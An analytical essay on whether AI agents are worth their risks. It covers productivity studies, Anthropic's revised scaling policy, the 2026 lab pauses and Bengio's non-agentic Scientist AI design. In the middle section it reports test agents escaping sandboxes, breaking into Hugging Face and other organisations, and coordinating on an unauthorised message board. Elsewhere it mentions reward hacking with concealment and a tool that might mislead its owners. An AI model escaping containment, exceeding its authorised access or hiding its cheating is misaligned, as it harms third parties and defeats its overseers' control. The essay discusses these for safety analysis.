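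| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These results allow a rough comparison between tools and agents. Autocomplete is plainly a tool, and alone it raised commits by 40% and releases by 10%. Going from autocomplete to the full set of products doubled commits but increased releases by only about 18%. This comparison overstates the value of autonomy, because the full set includes sync agents, and a sync agent that waits for approval is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Autocomplete and sync agents together raised commits by 140%, and adding async agents brought the increase to 180%. Letting the AI work alone therefore added only about a sixth to the commits that developers could produce with supervised AI.

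An earlier study found a similar gap between how much code AI writes and how much more work developers finish. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

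More software doesn't mean people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, most sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. It isn't possible to tell which from the data.

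App store figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. If a company replaces an expensive subscription this way, its gain would not appear in the figures for releases or downloads.

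### Why value lags behind capability

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to AI output being a poor substitute for human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is infinite, either can fully replace the other, as agents and workers can in Sytsma's model. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of about 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next, so a team gains little from ten times as much code if it can review only slightly more of it.

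When σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage produces a limited gain at the next. If human effort there stays fixed, output can rise to at most this multiple of its earlier level:

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which output at the later stage rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the exponent is −1/3 and the limit is about 1.26, so an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. The true limit is higher, because developers who write less code can spend more time reviewing it. The limit disappears if AI takes over the later stages completely.

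Reviewing AI-written code can take longer. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, after adjusting for size, but they found no increase in the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra work is modest in both studies, but it falls on reviewers, whose time is already the scarcest.

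METR's task lengths can therefore overstate what an agent is worth. At the limit of its horizon an agent still fails about half the time, so someone has to check each attempt and repair or redo the ones that failed. The finished work may also have to wait for a colleague, a customer or another department. A longer horizon still makes agents more valuable, but by less than one might expect from the number of hours.

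Companies also need time to learn how to use AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then increased with practice. Output took about nine months to double, though this estimate includes some of the company's general growth. The increase was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. Established companies have a lot of old code, so results from new projects may not predict theirs.

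Some of the delay comes from how companies organise work. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents with large gains from AI said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may be what makes AI profitable, though well-run companies may also be more likely both to redesign their workflows and to profit from AI. One respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Tokens have become cheaper, but agents use so many more of them that total bills have risen.

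Electricity and the internet also took a long time to have their full effect on the economy, as Sytsma points out in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025). If agents follow the same course, today's small profits are a poor forecast of their eventual value. The steady improvement with practice supports this view. The estimate of σ supports a more pessimistic one, in which gains stay small while people must review and approve the results. On either view, the largest gains would come only after companies had removed people from most of the remaining steps, which is the kind of autonomy supporters of a ban most want to prevent.

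### Private profit and social gain

Sytsma's model measures GDP, but a company decides whether to build or buy an agent based on its own profit, which can be larger or smaller than the gain to society.

Agents can add less to profits than to society as a whole because competition passes gains on to customers. Suppose every accountancy firm adopts agents, halves its costs and then has to halve its fees to keep its clients. The firms may earn no more than before, although their clients are much better off. A survey can therefore show flat profits even when the benefits to society are large. Companies that sell agents face the same pressure, and may keep only a small part of the value they create if several offer similar products.

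Profit can also exceed the social gain when a company takes business from its rivals. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year, and an agent costs $1 million and lets its owner take $3 million of profit from a competitor without one. If only one company buys an agent, it earns $12 million and the other earns $7 million. If both buy one, neither takes anything from the other, and each earns $9 million. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by buying, but if both buy, they earn $2 million less in total than if neither had. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which suggests that something similar may be happening in parts of the software market, where developers compete for an audience that isn't growing.

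This problem could become more common as agents begin to trade. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents that can send and receive money and negotiate for the people they represent. An agent that finds a cheaper way to ship goods creates value, but if it only bargains the shipping company down by $100, its owner gains what the shipping company loses. There is little evidence yet on what share of agents' earnings will come from each, partly because economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that companies add to production (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025).

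The source of the profit also affects how much society would lose from a ban. If agents mainly create new value, banning them makes society poorer, and companies have good reason to resist. If agents mainly help companies take business from one another, a ban that binds everyone does society little harm and could even benefit the companies. In the example above, both companies would earn $10 million again if neither could buy the agent, but each would still gain $2 million by secretly buying it.

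## Has danger slowed the companies that build agents?

If companies considered only profit, they would keep building agents regardless of safety concerns. In 2026, after their own agents broke into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work, usually for a few weeks, but neither gave up building agents.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to stop before any such harm occurred. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules from September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

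Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found them more interested in competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

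Competition played a part too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It says it might otherwise fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. The news site Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

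GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. Anthropic turned some of the unmet ones into industry-wide recommendations and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and asked why any other company should make one if Anthropic couldn't.

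The change is strong evidence that a company worried about safety won't commit in advance to stopping while its rivals continue, but weaker evidence about what the company would do if it faced actual danger. Before the change, Anthropic had met the policy's requirements and considered the burden reasonable, and it withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected trouble.

### The break-ins

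In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards because it expected an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out, and OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues work. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to METR findings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past the hacking test.

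OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the attack. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Until July, the danger had not slowed OpenAI much, perhaps because the people in charge hadn't recognised it.

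Anthropic found similar trouble when it examined its own tests. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### What stopped and what restarted

The table lists the main stoppages between the July attack and early December.

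| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks | The largest planned training run started on August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Releases of new models |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training restarted on October 1, without internet access |
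| OpenAI, late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | The release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* links the August pause to the Hugging Face attack. Axios gave its length in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer, and recorded the date it went ahead in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after that date, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "critical" level for hacking ability. It restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of testers, so the release wasn't careless, but the attack had delayed OpenAI's most capable product by weeks at most.

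Anthropic described its own measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The next day it released Claude Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, September 2026). Its summer pause seems to have affected certain kinds of training and testing without delaying that release.

A much smaller event caused OpenAI's September pause. An agent system training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI contained the incident, then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a limited connection to the internet.

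OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Since then it has trained its most advanced models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a stored copy of web material that agents can practise on without touching live websites. OpenAI says it will restore internet access when its safeguards justify that, but hasn't said what improvements it would need.

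Eleven days was long enough to close particular security holes, but OpenAI had also blamed the July attack on alignment, which nobody expected to solve in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, concedes that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI therefore resumed with better containment for agents whose goals it still didn't fully trust. The containment also seems to need work. The day before OpenAI described the restart publicly, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

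OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product because of those results, before the model had harmed any customer. In November, OpenAI was still citing the model as one it had held back.

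On November 6, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which also carries a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to a headline beside Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The company seems to have been more willing to release a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands than one that might go beyond its instructions.

### Calls for a slower pace

Many of the people who build these systems want more restraint than their employers have shown. By July 28, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories urged governments to help develop the technical and institutional means to keep future advances under human oversight, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog, but did not ask for a halt.

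Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the July attack showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgement, and he doesn't derive the timeline from a forecasting model.

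In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models are capable enough to study, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still doesn't want an open-ended pause. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints, at which a company would have to show that a model has specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

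His plan has three steps. Each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which may need an exemption from competition law. Governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

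Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Coordination adds little if each company can be relied on to do this, but Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

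Without the evaluators, outsiders would have only a company's word that it has stopped anything. OpenAI had already allowed a short version of the arrangement. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on its premises investigating the July attack, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic too. But the critic thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

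### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he would like to see. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei insisted the company was not responding to a security incident.

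Anthropic is using the pause to strengthen its defences. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is moving over 100 additional employees to safety and related work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the delay. He says Anthropic will wait longer if security is not good enough by January.

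Anthropic found its safeguards inadequate for the next model and postponed training, which is roughly what the abandoned pledge would have required. But it could now choose the length of the delay, and it was in a strong position to wait. It was at the forefront of the industry and had raised $81.3 billion eleven days earlier by listing its shares. In February, it had worried about having to stop while others overtook it.

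Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more caution he thinks is practical when a rule binds every company.

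OpenAI made a similar complaint about acting alone in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. They wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

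### Restraint or a brief interruption?

On a favourable reading, these companies stop when their agents prove dangerous, and they have become quicker to do so. OpenAI paused in August only after an attack on another company, but in September a contained escape was enough, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results alone. Anthropic's November delay followed no incident. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies will build agents whatever the danger.

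The less favourable reading is that companies stop only for as long as competition allows. The pauses in training that have ended so far lasted weeks, and OpenAI resumed with its alignment problem unsolved. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. In a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A researcher might instead judge the delay by how long it would take to make the next model safe.

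A company can sincerely fear advanced AI and still keep building it. One reader of the repost imagines that a careful developer has an 80% chance of building advanced AI safely and its rivals only 60%. If the careful developer stops and a rival takes its place, the chance of success falls by 20 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, but the reasoning explains why Amodei might call for everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. It also implies that stronger fears won't necessarily lead to longer pauses.

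None of these stoppages tested whether a company would give up agents for tools. OpenAI built its offline copy of the web so that agents could keep learning to browse, and both companies want to make agents safer so they can keep selling them. So far, danger has changed when and how they build agents, but neither company has given up building them.

The strongest evidence that danger slows these companies would be a pause that continued even after a rival released a better model. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but the company had other models to sell in the meantime. January will provide another test. Safety would plausibly be deciding the date if Anthropic published the standard its next model must meet, and either outside evaluators confirmed that the model met it or the company extended the delay because it didn't. A restart soon after a competitor's launch, with no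 published standard, would suggest the opposite.

It would also help to know what a company uses its computers for during a pause. Another reader of the repost wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and was about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public promise. Evaluators with access to the records could settle the question without a whistleblower by checking whether the computing power went to safety research or to the next product.

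## Could AI without agency deliver the same benefits?

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks society can have most of what agents promise without building them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that designs AI to understand the world without acting in it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that he calls the choice between agents and giving up AI's rewards a false one. He told the magazine that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth having if another version of the same AI escaped control and killed billions of people.

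Aguirre makes a similar case in Keep the Future Human. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, so AI can speed up their work without replacing them. He admits that cures would take longer and that this would be a real loss. But people could still build more autonomous systems later if someone found a safe way to, whereas they might never recover from a catastrophe.

A safe non-agentic system could be too weak to compete with agents, or it could be competitive but stop being safe once somebody else turned it into an agent. Bengio's design addresses safety in the most detail.

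### Weighing theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a weight. An inference machine answers questions by computing how probable each answer is under those theories.

The weights follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence:

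P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

P(theory) is how plausible the theory was before anyone saw the data, and P(data | theory) is how strongly the theory predicted that data. The probability of an answer is an average over all the theories, in which better-supported theories count for more:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure in one small trial. The world model might give a weight of 0.7 to the theory that the drug works, 0.2 to a badly run trial and 0.1 to luck. If these theories imply a 90%, 30% and 10% chance of the same result in a second trial, the system takes the weighted average and predicts a 70% chance (0.63 + 0.06 + 0.01). A system that used only the most likely theory would predict 90%. Averaging also accounts for unlikely dangers. If a theory with a weight of 0.05 implies a 40% chance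 of liver failure, the overall chance is at least 2%, however harmless the drug looks under the other theories.

No computer can work through every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these calculations. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, and that the system gets closer to it with more computing power. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception with more training compute.

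Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could help researchers directly, for instance by working out which experiment would best distinguish between rival theories. That would recover some of the advantage Gwern attributes to agents, which is that they can choose their own data, although people would still have to run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to help researchers design safer superintelligence, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

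Scientist AI's remaining use is as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit people have set. Bengio and colleagues propose this partly in case society builds agents despite the risks.

### Can training produce an honest predictor?

Karnofsky could say that his tool had no goal because programmers wrote its steps. But a trained predictor might pick up goals by imitating the people who wrote its training text, or from training that rewards answers people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent both in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

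To keep the system from imitating people, the design separates facts from claims. If a website says that a supplement cures flu, the training data records only that the website made this claim. The system has to estimate separately the probability that the supplement works. A component called the Explainer generates other statements that might be relevant, such as "the website sells the supplement". The Predictor assigns each one a probability and combines them into an answer, so people can inspect the reasoning. The system likewise treats text in which someone pleads not to die as evidence about that person rather than as an example to copy.

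The proposed safeguard against training for approval is called consequence invariance. It requires that nothing that happens after the system gives an answer can affect how training scores that answer. The system may learn to predict what its answers will cause, but training never favours a version of it because its answers had welcome effects. This addresses the old worry that an oracle could cause a bank run by forecasting one. Some forecasts could still be self-fulfilling, so if several different forecasts would each prove accurate once published, separate code chooses among them by rules that people can audit.

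That code also contains a guardrail on the predictor's own answers. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a system with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. But if each of a hundred answers raised the log-odds by 0.05 and these increases added up, the odds of harm would grow almost 150-fold without any single answer reaching the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and let whoever deploys the system choose a limit on the total.

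Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

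Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For 100 users to be harmed by 100 risky replies each, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

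Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caveat matters because a neural network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could misjudge thousands of replies at once, making R far larger than in the example. Nobody can directly compute R or C for a real system. Testers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the estimate right.

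The theorem is therefore best read as a precise list of what must be true for the predictor to be safe. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor might also hold beliefs it can't express in words, so its stated reasoning would leave out something important. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had published mainly designs and arguments. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of several central assumptions to future work.

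In the one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers switched off some of an ordinary language model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence. They then asked the model to identify the sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off signals during training and add noise during use, so a model might be able to detect whether it is being trained. The experiment is useful evidence of a problem with current models, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would avoid it.

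*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes LawZero as an organisation of roughly 40 people that hadn't decided what its product would be. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

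The attack on Hugging Face has since changed LawZero's priorities. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says he now expects serious trouble sooner, so LawZero has turned to goals it can reach earlier. He says current training methods almost always lead to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide it, and LawZero wants to demonstrate a method that doesn't. He compares current methods to paying drivers to arrive quickly while relying on speed cameras to restrain them, even though the drivers learn where the cameras are.

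### Many services instead of one agent

A society could also get the benefits of advanced AI from many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people usually picture advanced AI as a single mind with lasting goals, while software companies build products for particular tasks. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job with bounded time and resources. Together they could do every kind of work, including developing new services.

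For example, a hospital might need a program to translate patients' records from a language that existing software handles badly. One service could gather examples, another could design and train a translation model, and a third could look for mistakes. Hospital staff would decide whether to use the result. Each service would finish when it had delivered its part, and none would need a goal that outlasted the project.

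Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. In many accounts of superintelligence, an agent makes itself smarter, then uses its greater intelligence to do it again. He argued that AI services could speed up the research that produces better services, with people choosing which ones to build and release. Each improvement could then speed up the next without any single system improving itself. Independently built services could also check one another's work, which would make it harder for any of them to conceal a fault.

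This is a good reply to the claim that advanced AI must be a general agent, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what companies will prefer. People become the bottleneck if they have to pass work from each service to the next. If software passes it on and starts each service automatically, the whole collection may pursue a goal over many steps even though each part has a limited job. Aguirre also wants to combine limited components into more capable systems, but only if people can monitor and understand the combination.

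Drexler did not rule out that someone would build a dangerous general agent, but he argued that a world already equipped with highly capable services would be much better able to contain one. This defence requires the services to be available and widely used before the agent appears.

### What AlphaFold leaves to people

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of a narrow system that greatly advanced a science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often with accuracy close to that of an experiment. DeepMind and its partners have since published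 more than 200 million predicted structures.

AlphaFold is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It predicts a protein's structure, with a confidence score for each part, and a biologist decides how to use the prediction. It needs no general knowledge of the world and can't order chemicals or run a laboratory. Its developers trained it on a large public archive of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so the same approach may not work in fields that lack such data or a clear way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

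Biologists still have to choose which protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that changes its behaviour, and test whether the molecule is safe. They also have to check AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared them with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence predictions were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses, which speed up experiments without replacing them.

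Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and its makers spend one of them finding a protein's structure, a tool that finds it instantly still leaves eleven years. An agent could shorten more of the other steps by designing molecules, booking laboratory equipment and analysing results overnight, but it couldn't finish a five-year study of side effects in a week. Agents may therefore have a smaller advantage over tools in medicine than in software, where nearly all the work happens on a computer.

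AlphaFold also shows why Sytsma's Tool World, which assumes tools give researchers a fixed boost for twenty years, may be too pessimistic. A series of systems like AlphaFold, each advancing a different field, could raise the boost repeatedly. Nobody knows how many scientific problems suit this approach, and protein folding may have been an unusually good candidate.

### When the best plan is to use an agent

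Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI's advice could lead people to turn it into an agent. If a company asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the company's resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to let the AI pursue it as an agent, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

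This doesn't have to be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated proposal that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the tool's software into an agent. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would give the tool much the same influence as an agent. Armstrong adds that some tools might even mislead people about this part of the plan, depending on the preferences their programmers had set.

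One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default. If someone tells it to complete a limited task and stop, turning itself into an agent with a lasting goal would violate the instruction. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the tool does, and the plan it suggests could still be to create an agent. The commenter was unconvinced, noting that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps searches only routes, whereas Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that can search any kind of plan, including plans about its own software.

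Armstrong presented this as a toy case and said the real question was how far it generalises. Its weakest part is the suggestion of deception, which requires a system with preferences about what people do, and Bengio's predictor is supposed to have none. The rest of the argument needs only an accurate forecast. If an honest tool estimates that a project has a 40% chance of success under human management and 70% with an agent in charge, its owner has a strong reason to build the agent. The owner can refuse, as Karnofsky would point out, or ask only for plans that keep people in control. Armstrong's argument is therefore better evidence that people will be tempted to build agents than that tools will escape control.

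Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change is probably the more realistic danger, and it can happen without any advice from the tool.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor that can estimate the consequences of actions already does most of an agent's planning. Somebody who wants to reach a goal G can have a program list the actions available in the current situation s, ask the predictor how likely each is to lead to G, and carry out the one with the highest probability:

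chosen action = the a that maximises P(G | a, s)

The program records what happened, updates s and repeats until it reaches the goal. This is Karnofsky's calculation with an added instruction to execute. Running it can be cheap. If a task takes 50 steps, the program compares 20 actions at each step, and each prediction costs one cent, the whole task costs $10.

Existing research agents are not much more complicated. The British research agency ARIA tested a system called Albert on discovering scientific laws. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes Albert as "a simple phased multi-agent loop". An "explorer" makes the first observations, a "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a "director" chooses what to test next or decides to stop. Albert's memory is mainly a full log and a knowledge base.

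The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research, goes further. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), it takes research from idea to written paper, and one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference in 2025. Workshop review is a lower standard than most good research has to meet. Lu, Lu and colleagues, who introduced the first version in 2024, put the cost at less than $15 per paper, excluding the cost of training the underlying language model, which somebody else had already paid.

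Making some sort of agent from a capable model is therefore easy, but making a reliable one can be much harder. When programmers first ran GPT-4 in a loop in 2023, with programs such as AutoGPT, it often repeated itself or lost track of the task. Later models did better partly because developers had trained them to act over many steps. A predictor without that training might plan well but handle unfamiliar software badly, and improving it could take skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. The amount of work needed is uncertain, because nobody has yet tried to turn a large predictor of the kind LawZero proposes into an agent.

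The effort also depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can monitor customers and cut off anyone who appears to be running a forbidden agent. Once the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are public, anyone with suitable hardware can change it. Aguirre warns that people can usually strip the safeguards from such models. In 2023, for example, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

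LawZero's guardrail sits in separate code around the predictor, which makes it easier to audit but also easier for someone with a copy of the predictor to replace. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. Even a perfectly honest predictor could help a criminal by forecasting which attack would succeed.

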